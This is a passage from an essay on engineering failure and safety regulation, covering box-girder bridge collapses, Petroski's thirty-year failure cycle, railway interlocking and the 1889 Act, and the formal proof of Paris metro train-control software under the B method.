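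British designers of the 1960s often used codes written for simpler steel girders. Dowling (1975), in *Strength of Steel Box-Girder Bridges*, explains that many of their procedures did not apply directly to box girders, which made much wider use of thin, stiffened plate. *Box Girder Bridges*, a review of the designs, adds that nobody can predict or control the exact contours of the plates in a very large, thin-walled box. Calculations that assume flat plates are therefore unreliable.

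On 2 June 1970, workers at Milford Haven in Wales were using a 70-metre cantilever to position a 150-tonne bridge section when the cantilever collapsed, killing four of them. The diaphragm, a plate that stiffened the inside of the box girder above a pier, was too weak. Grace's Guide's *Milford Haven Bridge* reports that a later simulation suggested the load on such plates could have been twice what would make them buckle.

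The West Gate Bridge in Melbourne collapsed during construction on 15 October 1970, killing 35 people. The builders had raised one span in two halves, side by side, and found that one half was higher than the other, by 110 millimetres according to the Australian engineering magazine *Create*. Workers put ten eight-tonne concrete blocks on the higher half to press it down, and the top plating buckled. *Contractual lessons II* (Charrett, 2009) reports that they then removed about 30 bolts from a joint to relieve the buckle, and the span collapsed.

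West Gate only partly fits Sibly and Walker's explanation. Thin plates made the span easy to damage, but somebody also decided to remove the bolts. Google Arts & Culture's *Disaster At West Gate* records that the royal commission found "no unexpected failure of new or untested material" and blamed the "acts and omissions" of those building the bridge. The British inquiry under Alec Merrison likewise thought that poor site organisation at Milford Haven had wider significance than the faulty diaphragm.

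Merrison's committee drew up interim rules for checking box girders, and the government partly closed 42 bridges and delayed work on 61 others, according to a parliamentary question in Hansard (1971). The committee's full design rules drew on new research into how imperfections weaken compressed plates. It also called for independent checks of both the finished design and the erection method (Firth, *Learning from history*), a kind of check that Theodore Cooper had refused at Quebec.

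The British standard BS 5400 replaced Merrison's rules, and a European code followed. *Merrison Revolutionised Design after 1970 UK Box Girder Collapses* (2018) argues that both codes oversimplified his rules, and urges designers of very large bridges to return to the original research. If so, a new generation is again using rules without knowing what they are based on.

### Petroski's forecast

Henry Petroski extended the series in 1993. He expected another major failure around 2000 and thought the most likely type was the cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from the towers directly to the deck. He based this on engineering as well as the timing of past failures. He later wrote in a magazine published by the American Institute of Steel Construction that engineers had first intended the type for spans of no more than 1,200 feet, but that by the 1990s its spans were approaching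 3,000. Cables were shaking unexpectedly, often in rain, and engineers were fitting dampers after the bridges had opened. This reminded him of suspension bridges in the years before the Tacoma Narrows collapse.

When Petroski reviewed the forecast in American Scientist (2004), no completed cable-stayed bridge had failed catastrophically. He proposed that London's Millennium Bridge, a shallow suspension footbridge over the Thames, had fulfilled the forecast instead. It opened in June 2000 and closed three days later because it swayed alarmingly.

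People push slightly sideways as they walk, left with one foot and right with the other, so the sideways push repeats at half the rate of their footsteps. Designers had allowed for the vertical force of footsteps but not the sideways force. London's Millennium Bridge naturally swayed at close to the rate of this sideways push. Once it began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it sway more. A new footbridge in Paris, the Passerelle Solferino, had closed in 1999 because of the same effect, although 150 people had danced on it in a test before it opened. Engineers added dampers to the Millennium Bridge, and it reopened in February 2002.

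The two footbridges show how a neglected effect can become decisive, but they are weak evidence for the forecast because they were the wrong type of bridge and neither fell. *Bridge Failures and Lessons Learnt* (Fish, 2025) distinguishes a collapse, which is sudden and total, from a failure, which can be anything from a worn expansion joint to an urgent closure. All five earlier cases were collapses. If closures count, Sibly and Walker's series should also have included closures from earlier decades, and there is no reason to think those came thirty years apart.

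The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007. Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of* quotes Petroski saying soon afterwards that "2007 might still be in the range", though he had not yet studied the bridge. He later left it out of the series because the cause was undersized steel plates, not a new type of behaviour. He was right to leave it out, but he had been willing to accept 2007 as fitting his prediction. A window that extends seven years after 2000 should also extend seven years before it, so it would cover fifteen years, or half the cycle. A major collapse at a random date would have an even chance of falling inside it.

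### Timing and extrapolation

The thirty-year cycle is weak for other reasons too. Brady and Petroski both describe the study, but neither gives a rule for picking these five failures out of 143 accidents. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* describes another study that found 503 bridge failures in the United States between 1989 and 2000. With that many failures to choose from and no fixed definition of "major", someone could probably find a series with almost any spacing. The engineer Alan Hayward questioned the cycle in *The Structural Engineer* in 2013, and Petroski called the regularity an open question, which the years around 2030 would test again.

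The claim that designers fail by extending a successful method once too often doesn't depend on the dates. It has some support from a much larger survey by the German engineer Joachim Scheer, who collected at least 440 bridge failures. According to The Happy Pontist, a bridge engineer's blog, Scheer found that more detailed calculation would have prevented hardly any of them. In many of the failures, the designers had never considered what brought the bridge down.

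Still, extrapolation explains only a small share of bridge failures. In the American study, floods and related damage caused 53 per cent and design errors 2.6 per cent. Blockley (1977), in *Analysis of Structural Failures*, scored 23 major accidents against a set list of factors and found that various kinds of human error dominated. Extrapolation also explains some of the five famous cases better than others. For example, none of the Tay Bridge's individual spans was longer than engineers were used to.

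These studies also start from failures, so they cannot show how often a stretched design succeeds. Cable-stayed bridges grew to more than twice their intended maximum span, and when Brady reviewed Petroski's forecast in 2013, none had failed in the way Petroski expected. Their engineers saw the cables shaking and added dampers. Petroski worried that this success would make them overconfident, since they still did not fully understand the aerodynamics. He may yet be right, but so far the warnings seem to have worked. Stretching a rule is dangerous mainly when nobody looks for new behaviour, or when people see it and assume it is harmless, as they did at Tacoma.

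### Summaries and theories

A rule such as Perronet's summarises experience with existing bridges. An engineer can apply it to a span three times as long as any of theirs and still get an answer, with no sign that the answer is worthless. The thirty-year cycle has the same defect, because it identifies no cause that would make the interval thirty years instead of fifteen or fifty.

To make predictions about bridges unlike those already built, a theory has to include the causes of failure and how they change with size, weight and shape. For example, an engineer can use a deck's shape, mass, stiffness and damping to estimate the wind speed at which flutter, a dangerous twisting motion, would begin. Testing a model in a wind tunnel can then reveal an error in the estimate before anyone orders the steel.

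A theory can predict only the kinds of failure it describes. Deflection theory was sound enough for engineers to keep using it after 1940, and it predicted how untried bridges would behave under traffic. But it had no term for how a moving deck changes the wind around it, so Moisseiff could not have found the flutter by doing the same calculation more carefully. To know that the theory no longer applied, he would have needed to ask what it assumed about wind and whether that was still true for such a light, narrow deck.

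## Interlocking and the law that compelled railways to use it

Unlike the designer of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, railway managers knew from the start what they had to prevent: two trains in the same place. Rapier (1874) began *On the Fixed Signals of Railways* with the "trite axiom" that two solid bodies cannot occupy the same space at once. Engineers had worked out good ways of keeping trains apart by about 1860, but it took another thirty years and a disaster before the law required every passenger line to use them.

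### From time intervals to the block system

On the first railways, trains were slow and few, a timetable kept them apart, and each driver kept his own lookout. As traffic grew, companies stationed policemen at stations and junctions to signal to drivers (Byles, 1910, *The First Principles of Railway Signalling*). In Britain, according to *Early Railway Signals*, an arm held out level meant proceed, an arm straight up meant caution, and both arms up meant stop. A driver who saw no policeman assumed that the line was clear. The first fixed signals were boards or lamps on posts, which were used when policemen were busy elsewhere.

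To prevent rear-end collisions, companies separated trains by a time interval. On the Great Western Railway, the policeman showed danger for five minutes after a train had passed, caution for five more, and then all clear. This worked as long as the first train kept moving. If it broke down beyond the policeman's view, the signal still changed to clear on time, and the next driver got no warning unless somebody from the stranded train ran back along the track.

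The block system, which William Cooke proposed in 1842, separated trains by distance instead of time. The company divided its line into sections and allowed only one train into each at a time. When a train left signal box A for box B, the signalman at A telegraphed "train on line" to B and kept his own signal at danger until B reported that the train had arrived. Some companies preferred a weaker version called permissive block, in which A could send a second train unless B objected. Rapier thought this gave very little protection, because B's warning was useless if the second train had just left. By about 1870 the leading companies had the block system on their main lines.

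Byles records three objections from railway officials: the block system would hold up traffic, weaken drivers' sense of responsibility, and create new dangers. Long sections did delay trains, but a company could shorten them by adding signal boxes, and its line then carried more trains than before. The new dangers came largely from companies that mixed the block system with time intervals because they thought it impossible to keep a section to one train. They then blamed the block system for the accidents that followed. The system was meant to take responsibility away from drivers, because a driver at speed could not stop within the distance he could see.

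### The invention of interlocking

At a junction, a signal can also send a train over points that are set the wrong way, or into the path of another train. At first, policemen walked to each signal and set of points to work them by hand. In the 1840s they began to work signals from a distance by wire. This saved walking but made it easier for a man to clear the signal first, meaning to set the points afterwards, and then forget them.

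In 1843 Charles Hutton Gregory connected the signals at Bricklayers' Arms Junction in London to a row of foot stirrups, arranged so that pressing one blocked any that conflicted with it. The switchman worked the points separately, by hand, and nothing stopped him from setting them against the signals. At East Retford in 1852, after a train had been signalled to start towards points that were still open, the railway fixed a flat bar with a hole in it to the points. The signal's rod could pass through the hole only when the points were set for the main line, and once through, it held them in place.

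According to Polunnio Ltd's *Saxby & Farmer*, John Saxby, who worked for the London, Brighton and South Coast Railway, patented a way of working points and signals "simultaneously" in 1856. Byles dates the first locking frame, a row of levers with this kind of protection, to that year. Rapier had a stricter definition. He called points and signals "interlocked" only if the signal could not start to clear until the points had finished moving, and the points could not start to move until the signal was fully back at danger. Those that moved together he called merely "connected", because the signal sometimes moved when the points did not.

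Austin Chambers designed the first British frame to meet that definition because a government inspector demanded interlocking. Calvert (2004), in *Principles of Interlocking*, explains that in 1859 Colonel Yolland of the Board of Trade would not approve the layout at Willesden Junction until the company interlocked its points and signals. In Chambers's frame, rods from the signals had to pass through holes in plates moved by the point levers. The French engineer Pierre-Auguste Vignier had installed a similar device at four junctions in 1855. Saxby brought out a frame that moved points and signals in sequence in 1860.

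### A junction with three levers

Suppose a junction has three levers. P sets the points for the main line or the branch, M clears the main-line signal, and B clears the branch signal. M may be pulled only if P is set for the main line, and B only if P is set for the branch. Each lever has two positions, so there are eight combinations.

| Points (P) | Main signal (M) | Branch signal (B) | Allowed? |
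|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Stop | Stop | Yes |
| Main | Clear | Stop | Yes |
| Main | Stop | Clear | No |
| Main | Clear | Clear | No |
| Branch | Stop | Stop | Yes |
| Branch | Stop | Clear | Yes |
| Branch | Clear | Stop | No |
| Branch | Clear | Clear | No |

The interlocking allows four combinations. It needs no separate rule against clearing both signals at once, because M and B require the points to be in opposite positions.

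The table covers only levers at rest. A machine like Saxby's of 1856 could end every pull in an allowed combination and still show a clear signal while the points were halfway across. The frame therefore also needs a rule that P cannot move while either signal is clear. A signalman who has just let a main-line train through and now expects one for the branch must return M to stop, then move P, then clear B, because the frame blocks any other order.

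In 1870, James Deakin of the signalling firm Stevens and Sons invented a simple way to enforce these rules. Each lever slides a notched metal blade, and a bar with wedges fixed to it lies across the blades. When the signalman pulls M, its blade pushes the bar sideways and drives a wedge into a notch in P's blade, so P cannot move. If P is already set for the branch, its notch is out of line, so the wedge meets solid metal and M cannot move.

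One wedge therefore enforces two statements, "if M is clear, P is set for the main line" and "if P is set for the branch, M is at stop". The second is the contrapositive of the first, so each is true whenever the other is. Signal engineers used this equivalence as a drafting rule, so they had to consider each pair of levers only once.

They wrote the results in a locking table. Calvert gives one for a junction with a single set of points and four signals, two for trains approaching the points from one side and two for trains coming the other way:

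| Lever pulled | What it locks |
|---|---|
| 1: signal onto the main line | Signals 2, 3 and 4 at stop; points set for the main line |
| 2: signal onto the branch | Signals 3 and 4 at stop; points set for the branch |
| 3: signal from the main line | Points set for the main line |
| 4: signal from the branch | Points set for the branch |

Five levers have 32 combinations, and these four rows rule out all but six. In those six, for each position of the points, either every signal is at stop or exactly one of the two suitable signals is clear. The points lever doesn't need a row because the contrapositives of the other rows already imply its constraints.

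Considering levers in pairs made large frames manageable. Rapier describes an 80-lever frame at Lincoln that handled trains arriving and departing in twelve directions. Eighty levers can be set in about a million billion billion combinations, but they form only 3,160 pairs. Where a rule depended on a third lever, the table had an extra column for that condition. By 1873 the London and North Western Railway alone had about 13,000 levers.

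A locking table is a specification for the levers. Each row consists of if-then statements, which the frame physically enforces. The frame therefore applied formal logic mechanically, but its designers were not using a formal method, because they proved nothing about the table. They drew it up by judgement and built the frame, and an inspector tested the locking before the line opened. Such proofs came much later, after computers had replaced the levers.

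The frame also locks only the levers, not the points. If the rod to the points breaks, the lever can move while the points stay where they are, and the frame then lets the signalman clear the wrong signal. The microwave oven's jammed door switch caused the same kind of error. Moving the levers into a signal box made this danger worse at first, because signalmen in a distant box could no longer see whether the points had closed properly. After a serious express train accident at Wigan in 1873, opponents of interlocking blamed the new system.

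They had found a weakness, and engineers responded by adding more locking. They fitted a bolt that could enter its hole only when the points had fully closed. They connected the bolt to a bar beside the rail that had to rise before the bolt could come out. The bar was longer than the widest gap between a vehicle's wheels, so it could not rise while a train was passing over it. Later they ran the signal wire through a detector at the points, which stopped the signal from clearing if the points lay the wrong way.

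### Inspectors without power over old lines

Since 1842 the Board of Trade had been able to postpone the opening of a new passenger line, a month at a time, until its inspectors were satisfied. In 1871 Parliament made clear that this power also covered new stations and junctions on existing lines. The inspectors' written requirements followed the best practice of the leading companies and became stricter as that practice improved. The inspectors didn't require any device that was not already proven in use.

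Once a line was open, however, the inspectors had almost no power over its signalling. Byles points out the odd result that a new line might have every modern safeguard while an older one with far more traffic had none. Inspectors investigated accidents on the old lines and published recommendations, but companies were free to ignore them. According to Hansard, an MP told the Commons in July 1889 that many companies had ignored them for years.

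Parliament had tried publicity first. An Act of 1873 made every company report how many miles it worked on the block system and how many of its junctions, sidings and crossings met the inspectors' usual requirements for interlocking. A similar Act for brakes followed in 1878. The returns showed which companies were behind, but neither Act required them to catch up.

### The Armagh collision

On the morning of 12 June 1889, a train full of Sunday-school children and their companions left Armagh, in the north of Ireland, for an outing to Warrenpoint. The driver, Thomas McGrath, had expected 13 vehicles and found 15. He told the stationmaster he could not take so many, and the stationmaster replied that other drivers did not grumble. McGrath then decided he could manage and turned down help from the engine of the next train. His own engine stalled about 200 yards from the top of a three-mile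 climb.

Mr Elliott, the railway clerk in charge of the excursion, decided to split the train, take the front five vehicles to the next station and come back for the other ten. The train had a continuous brake, which the driver could apply along its whole length, but it was not automatic, so it stopped working on any vehicles uncoupled from the engine. Only a hand brake in the last carriage and some stones under the wheels held the rear ten on the slope. When McGrath tried to start the front portion, it rolled back slightly and bumped the rear vehicles, which crushed the stones and began to run downhill.

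The regular 10.35 train was already climbing towards them. It had left Armagh about twenty minutes after the excursion, and because the line did not use the block system, nobody had to check first that the excursion had reached the next station. The driver of the second train saw the carriages coming and had braked to about 5 miles an hour when they hit his engine. The carriages had run a mile and a half and were probably travelling at about 40. The collision killed 78 people, 22 of them aged 15 or under, and injured about 260. Railway staff had locked many of the carriage doors on both sides to stop the children from opening them, which probably prevented some passengers from jumping out.

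In the Board of Trade's official report, *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*, the inspector C. S. Hutchinson put most of the blame for the immediate cause on Elliott. The company's rules required him to send a guard back 1,200 yards to stop any following train, and to keep a guard in the brake carriage until he was sure the brake would hold. Hutchinson repeated the manoeuvre with a similar train and found that the hand brake alone could hold ten vehicles after a bump. He concluded that somebody had either not applied it fully or loosened it. Passengers were riding in the same compartment and could have reached the handle.

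He then asked what equipment would have helped. He thought an automatic brake, which goes on by itself when a train comes apart, would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision. The block system would only have made it less deadly, because the second train would still have been at Armagh and the runaway carriages would have lost some speed on level track before hitting a stationary engine or running into a goods yard. Interlocking would have made no difference, because the collision involved no conflict between points and signals, but Armagh still led Parliament to make interlocking compulsory.

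### What the 1889 Act required

Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the minister in charge of the Board of Trade, introduced a Bill on 15 July. It also dealt with couplings between vehicles and replacing level crossings with bridges. Eight days later he told the Commons that the Bill had met "very large and persistent opposition", according to Hansard. He introduced a replacement on 30 July, which became law on 30 August, eleven weeks after the collision.

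The first section of the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* allowed the Board of Trade to order any railway company, within a set time, to do three things:

- use the block system on its passenger lines;
- interlock the points and signals on those lines;
- fit continuous brakes to every passenger train.

The brakes had to act instantly, work on every vehicle, and apply automatically if the connection along the train failed. The driver and the guards had to be able to apply them. The company had to use them every day and build them from durable materials. Before making an order, the Board had to consider how much traffic the line carried and listen to the company. It could also allow exceptions.

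Byles notes that the orders did not define the block system or interlocking and apparently left companies to choose their own methods. The Act therefore specified what the equipment had to achieve without fixing its design, which avoided much of what Brunel had feared from rules for bridges.

None of the three remedies was new. When the Lords debated the Bill, its sponsor said that a very large number of passenger vehicles already had continuous brakes. Leading companies had used the block system and interlocking on their main lines for about twenty years. But according to Hansard, the Great Northern Railway of Ireland, whose trains had collided at Armagh, used the block system on only 23 of its 518 miles in July 1889. None of its engines or carriages had a brake that met the Board's requirements.

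The company was also slow to change, putting only 16 more miles on the block system during 1890. According to Hansard for June 1891, it met the inspectors' interlocking requirements in 125 of 473 cases, or about a quarter. A "case" was usually a single junction, crossing or siding connection on a passenger line. By then the Board had ordered the company to finish all three improvements by May 1892, and had authorised it to raise £60,220 of new capital for the work, or about £111 per mile of its railway. The company was not typical, as no other railway of any size in the United Kingdom had a smaller share of its lines on the block system.

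The Act succeeded where publicity had failed. By 1910 every passenger line in Britain and Ireland had to have all three safeguards, apart from exceptions the Board had approved. It is harder to say how many lives interlocking alone saved, because the companies that were behind had to install it along with the block system and better brakes.

### The slower American path

American railroads could buy the same equipment, and the first imported British frame went to Trenton, New Jersey, in 1870. But by Calvert's figures, one English company, the North Eastern, had about three times as many interlocking levers in 1882 as the whole United States had in 1885.

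The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, repeatedly asked Congress to require the block system, in stages, on all but the quietest passenger lines. In July 1907 it appointed a Block Signal and Train Control Board, which Congress had authorised to investigate and test safety devices but not to order railroads to install them. The board agreed that the block system should be compulsory. It considered American block signals already well developed, so it spent most of its time on inventions that would stop a train automatically or give the driver a signal inside the cab.

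The Signal Engineer's *First Annual Report of the Block Signal and Train Control Board* (1909) shows how little this produced at first. The board had received plans for 371 devices and finished reviewing 184, and it thought 12 of those were worth trying on a working railroad. It would not approve a cab signal that the Northern Railway of France had used for up to twenty years on most of its lines. The device blew a whistle when the signal ahead was at caution, and the board objected that a broken wire would produce the same silence as a clear line. Nobody could tell how often the device had failed, so its long service was poor evidence that it worked.

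In 1908 the board also published the mileage of American railroad that used the block system, much as Britain had begun to do in 1873. The delay did not come from a lack of inventiveness, since lines in Boston, New York and Philadelphia already had automatic train stops, which in Europe were in use only on the London Underground. Many American lines carried much less traffic than British ones, and Byles thought that some could run safely with simpler signals or none. That weakened the case for compulsion on quiet lines, which the Commission had already proposed to exempt, but not on busy ones.

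## Formal proof of train-control software

A mechanical locking frame could stop a signalman from clearing the wrong signal, but not a driver from passing a signal at danger. Equipment that prevents this must continuously calculate the train's speed, its braking distance and the length of free track ahead. Computers took over this work in Paris at the end of the 1980s, and the engineers responsible soon found that they could not learn enough about the programs by testing them.

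### SACEM and the faults that tests missed

RATP, the Paris public transport operator, wanted to run trains on the RER line A every 2 minutes instead of every 2.5. Its new system, SACEM, went into service in 1989 and protected trains automatically at the shorter spacing. In *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems* (1994), Dehbonei and Mejia, engineers at the manufacturer GEC-Alsthom, described SACEM as the first French signalling system in which software played a major part in safety. They wrote that their industry had fully mastered the safety procedures for electronic and electromechanical equipment but had nothing similar for computers.

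The developers had already finished validating SACEM when tests on site showed it behaving unsafely. *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016) does not describe the faults, but says that they made RATP doubt validation based on tests. Software experts then tried to prove the safety-critical code correct by hand. They found and fixed dangerous bugs that the test campaigns had missed.

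The proofs used a technique devised by the computer scientist Tony Hoare. The person doing the proof writes down a precondition, which must be true before a piece of code runs, and a postcondition, which must be true afterwards. They then prove that if the code starts with the precondition true, it always ends with the postcondition true. For a routine that checks the train's speed, the postcondition might be "if the speed is above the limit, the emergency brake is on". The proof covers every possible speed, including those a tester would not try.

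A proof is of little use if the postcondition is wrong, so the authorities certifying SACEM asked for a separate check of the postconditions. In response, the engineers used a new method called B to write a mathematical specification of the safety-critical modules, and derived new postconditions from it. Dehbonei and Mejia found these more adequate and more complete than the originals.

For its next big project, RATP decided to have the software proved during development. In 1993 it paid for Atelier B, an industrial version of the tools for B. Two years later it required its supplier, Matra Transport International, to use B for the train-protection software of line 14, a new driverless metro line.

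### How the B method works

Jean-Raymond Abrial, one of the experts who had worked on SACEM, invented B. Developers using B write a specification in mathematics and turn it into a program in small steps, proving each step. Suppose the software has to keep the front of a train from passing its movement limit, the furthest point the train is currently allowed to reach.

The developers start with an abstract machine. This is a module containing some data, a statement about the data that must always be true, and the operations that can change the data. Here the data are two whole numbers, *front* and *limit*, measured in metres from the start of the line. The statement that must always be true is called the invariant:

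front ≤ limit

The machine has two operations. "Advance" moves the train forward by *d* metres, and may run only if front + d ≤ limit. "New limit" replaces the limit with a number *n* sent from the trackside.

A tool then reads the machine and generates the proof obligations, the individual mathematical statements that somebody or something must prove. One covers the starting values, and each operation has its own:

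- Advance: if front ≤ limit and front + d ≤ limit, then front + d ≤ limit.
- New limit: if front ≤ limit, then front ≤ n.

The first is obviously true. The second is false, because a train at 900 metres with a limit of 1,000 might receive a new limit of 800. The prover cannot complete the proof, so the developers find the error without a tester having to think of that case. Once they add the condition that *n* must be at least *front*, the prover can complete the proof. If the starting values also satisfy the invariant, it always holds, like the rule about the microwave oven's heater.

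The corrected machine is still dangerous. If the train's front is at 900 metres and the train is still moving when the limit drops to 900, it satisfies the invariant and then slides past the limit. The designers should have written that *front plus the braking distance* must not exceed the limit, but they could not have learned this from any proof about the original invariant. In the process that Dehbonei and Mejia describe, a safety team first identifies the system states that could lead to an accident, and the designers then translate the team's findings into invariants.

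The next step is refinement, which replaces the abstract data and operations with ones closer to a real program. Suppose the on-board computer stores each position as a 200-metre section of track and a distance into that section. A position of 900 metres becomes section 4, 100 metres, and the limit of 1,000 metres becomes section 5, 0 metres. The developers state how the two versions correspond (position = 200 × section + distance), and the tool generates new obligations to show that the refined operations do only what the abstract ones allow. If a programmer compares only the section numbers, a train 150 metres into section 5 will seem to be within its limit, and one of the obligations will be impossible to prove.

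Developers repeat this until the mathematics is close enough to ordinary programming for software to translate it into code automatically, usually in Ada. They cannot use some common programming features, including floating-point numbers.

### Line 14

Line 14 opened in October 1998. The proved software located the trains, supervised their speed, managed their movement limits and applied the brakes. By ter Beek and colleagues' figures, it took about 115,000 lines of B and produced 27,800 proof obligations. Atelier B proved more than 90 per cent of them automatically, and people had to guide the proofs of another 8.1 per cent, or about 2,250. The software for the shuttle at Roissy airport later produced 43,610 obligations, but people had to guide only 3.3 per cent of the proofs, or about 1,440.

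The line 14 developers ran no unit tests, which check one small component at a time, on the safety-critical code, but after the proof they tested the assembled software and the complete system. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) reports that these tests found no bugs and that none had appeared in service. Bonvoisin adds that the software had never needed modification. On SACEM, by contrast, the proof came after the tests and found faults.

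B covers only part of such a system. Lecomte and colleagues describe a typical train-protection program with about 100,000 lines of B and another 110,000 handwritten lines for functions that do not affect safety. The machine also does not check every step of the proof. When the prover cannot prove an obligation, somebody has to work out whether the program is wrong or the prover lacks a mathematical rule it needs. Users of Atelier B can add rules, and the developers of this program added 3,000. The tool could prove 85 per cent of these, which left about 450 for people to prove on paper. A mistake in one of those could lead the prover to accept a false obligation, so an outside reviewer has to check them.

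Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with an interest in the method. Bonvoisin worked for RATP, which had paid for Atelier B and insisted on its use. Lecomte and colleagues work for ClearSy, which develops the tool, and Lecomte also co-wrote ter Beek's history. Nobody built line 14 a second time by conventional methods, so it is hard to separate the effect of proof from that of a careful team and a demanding customer. An accident on a driverless metro would be difficult to hide, but the software could still contain a fault that has never caused trouble.

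### Proving software that suppliers had already tested

RATP's later projects offer a better comparison, because its engineers tried to prove software that had already been through a supplier's own checks.

They did so because RATP could no longer insist on B. When it began renewing its older metro lines in the early 2000s, only Alstom and Siemens, which had taken over from Matra, used the method, and European procurement law required fair competition. In its tenders, RATP therefore asked for B or another method that the bidder could show had equivalent power of proof. Some suppliers offered software developed with tools such as SCADE, which describe a program in precise mathematical terms and can generate code from that description, but do not prove the program safe.

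RATP responded with a set of tools that could prove properties of such software without changing how the supplier developed it. Thales used them on the computerised interlockings of lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. An interlocking for a large station has far too many states to check one by one, and the model checkers of the 1990s could handle only small networks. Newer tools combine a short search with an argument by induction. They first check that the system cannot reach an unsafe state within, say, ten steps of starting. They then prove that ten safe steps in a row are always followed by another safe one. Together these show that the system stays safe indefinitely, without the tool having to list all its states.

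From 2010, RATP's own engineers used a similar approach, called PERF, on the train-control software of lines 5 and 13. A translation program turns the supplier's source code into a mathematical model. The engineers add the safety requirements and their assumptions about the equipment around the software, and the tool tries to prove that the requirements always hold. If they don't, it produces a counterexample that the engineers can trace back through the program.

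According to Bonvoisin, PERF revealed unsafe bugs every time RATP used it, all of which the earlier validation had missed, and the suppliers could fix them before the software went into service. This is stronger evidence for the value of formal proof than line 14's clean record, because the same programs had gone through both kinds of check. It would be stronger if Bonvoisin said how many bugs there were and how likely they were to cause an accident, though a second round of testing by a fresh team might also have found some of them.

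Bonvoisin also estimates that replacing validation tests with proof cut overall validation work by roughly 25 per cent. The first use on a project costs about as much as conventional methods, partly because the tools have to be adapted to each supplier's way of working. The savings come later, when somebody changes the software and needs to know that nothing has broken.

### What the proofs take for granted

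In the small example above, *front* is a number in a computer's memory. On a real train, the computer may estimate it by counting turns of the wheels. If the wheels slide on wet rails, they turn too little for the distance covered, and the train is further along than the computer estimates. The software can then satisfy its invariant while the real train is past its limit. Boulanger's *The use of formal method for developing railway safety critical software* gives a requirement from line 14 that nobody can prove from the program alone: the train locations that the software computes must agree with the actual locations on the line.

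Event-B, an extension of B from the mid-1990s, lets engineers include the software's surroundings in the model. For the sliding wheels, they could add a second number for the train's true position and state the assumption that it is never more than 10 metres ahead of the estimate. They could then prove that the train stays within its limit, provided the software allows for those 10 metres as well as the braking distance. The assumption may still be false, but because it is stated explicitly, somebody can measure whether it holds.

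Alstom had used B to develop the trackside software of a control system for metro lines, so it knew that the program matched its specification, but not that the specified calculations would keep trains apart. ClearSy and the University of Düsseldorf helped it build Event-B models that connected the trains' actual positions with the protected zones the software calculated around them.

Engineers first tried to model entire systems in Event-B and ended up with models too large to handle. On the New York subway, ClearSy instead wrote down why the signalling was safe and formalised that argument in separate models of a page or two each. The models covered collisions, speeding and running over unlocked points. The work revealed assumptions built into one part of the system about another, which ClearSy passed on to the people responsible. A second New York project took half the effort because ClearSy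 could reuse much of the first.

The software also needs data about the particular line, such as signal positions, gradients and speed limits. If the data put a signal in the wrong place, even a perfectly proved program will use the wrong position. In the early 2000s people checked such data by hand, which could mean comparing 100,000 items with 1,000 rules while the data kept changing, and usually took more than six months. Engineers now write the rules in the language of B, and a tool checks the data against them in minutes. When Siemens first tried one of these tools on deliberately corrupted data, it expected to find three errors and found four. Writing the rules still takes time, and independent engineers have to check them.

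A proof about a program assumes that the computer runs it correctly. Lecomte and colleagues point out that software cannot meet the highest safety level by itself, because the hardware may fail. ClearSy's platform translates each program into machine code in two different ways and runs both versions on each of two processors. If any of the four results differs, the faulty processor restarts. This guards against broken hardware and translation errors, but a mistake in the specification would affect all four results.

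A coded processor can catch many hardware faults with a single chip, because it stores numbers in a form that errors are likely to make invalid. As a simplified example, suppose it multiplies every number by 97. It stores 3 as 291 and 5 as 485, and adding them gives 776, which is 97 × 8. If a fault flips one binary digit of the result, the new number can't be a multiple of 97, so the system can detect the fault and stop the train. Real codes are more elaborate, since they must also detect when the processor performs the wrong operation or uses an old value.

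### What the European standards require

Europe's rules for railway software came after these first successes. CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, approved EN 50128 in November 2000 and published it as *Railway applications* (2001). According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Railway standards*, CENELEC adapted its railway standards from a general industrial safety standard, taking account of experience with SACEM and line 14. CENELEC replaced EN 50128 with EN 50716, published as *Railway Applications* (2023). National standards bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw the older standard.

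Both standards grade software by safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 for software whose failure carries the greatest risk. Published accounts disagree about what the standards require at the top levels. In one passage, ter Beek and colleagues call formal methods "mandatory" under EN 50128, and in another they call them "strongly recommended". Bonvoisin writes "highly recommended", as do ter Beek, Fantechi and Gnesi (2025) in *Formal Methods for Industrial Critical Systems*.

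The difference matters, because these are defined terms. In AdaCore's *CENELEC EN 50128*, a guide to the older standard, developers must use a mandatory technique, but may replace a highly recommended one if they explain why. EN 50716 has the same two grades, and its text settles the question for the current rules. For checking software components at SIL 3 and 4, it grades the main techniques as follows and approves two ways of combining them:

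| Technique | Grade at SIL 3 and 4 | Combination with proof | Combination without proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Highly recommended | Yes | No |
| Static analysis | Highly recommended | No | Yes |
| Running and testing the software | Mandatory | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring how much of the code the tests cover | Highly recommended | Yes | Yes |

A developer who follows the last column can omit formal proof without explaining why, because the independent assessor must accept an approved combination of techniques. Testing is the mandatory technique. The rules for describing a design are looser still. They list formal methods among ten highly recommended kinds of modelling, and a developer has to choose only one, which could be a flow diagram.

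According to CENELEC's introduction to EN 50716, nobody yet knows how to prove that safety software of any real complexity is free of faults, especially faults in its specification and design. This is compatible with the record of line 14, where the developers proved that the program met its specification but not that the specification was right.

Artificial intelligence and machine learning are "not recommended" at all four levels. Developers may still use them if they record their reasons. A draft amendment, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), adds guidance to clear up misunderstandings about this but does not change the requirements or recommendations.

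### Why most developers still rely on tests

Formal methods have not become normal practice for critical software. Ter Beek, Fantechi and Gnesi say this is true even of railways, where most of the success stories come from. Part of the reason is that suppliers can meet the standards by testing their software, without formal proof.

B also changes how a company works. It eliminates unit testing and most integration testing and shifts the effort to writing specifications, which requires people who are comfortable with abstraction. Bonvoisin says such people were hard to find until the mid-2000s. ClearSy, which has tried to introduce B in almost every industry, has heard companies object that they do not hire people with doctorates, or that formal methods suit trains, which move in one dimension, but not aircraft, which move in three. The second objection is weak as stated, but B's suitability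 may depend on the kind of program. Dehbonei and Mejia used B only for programs that did one thing at a time and always gave the same output for the same input, and they would not vouch for its use on other kinds.

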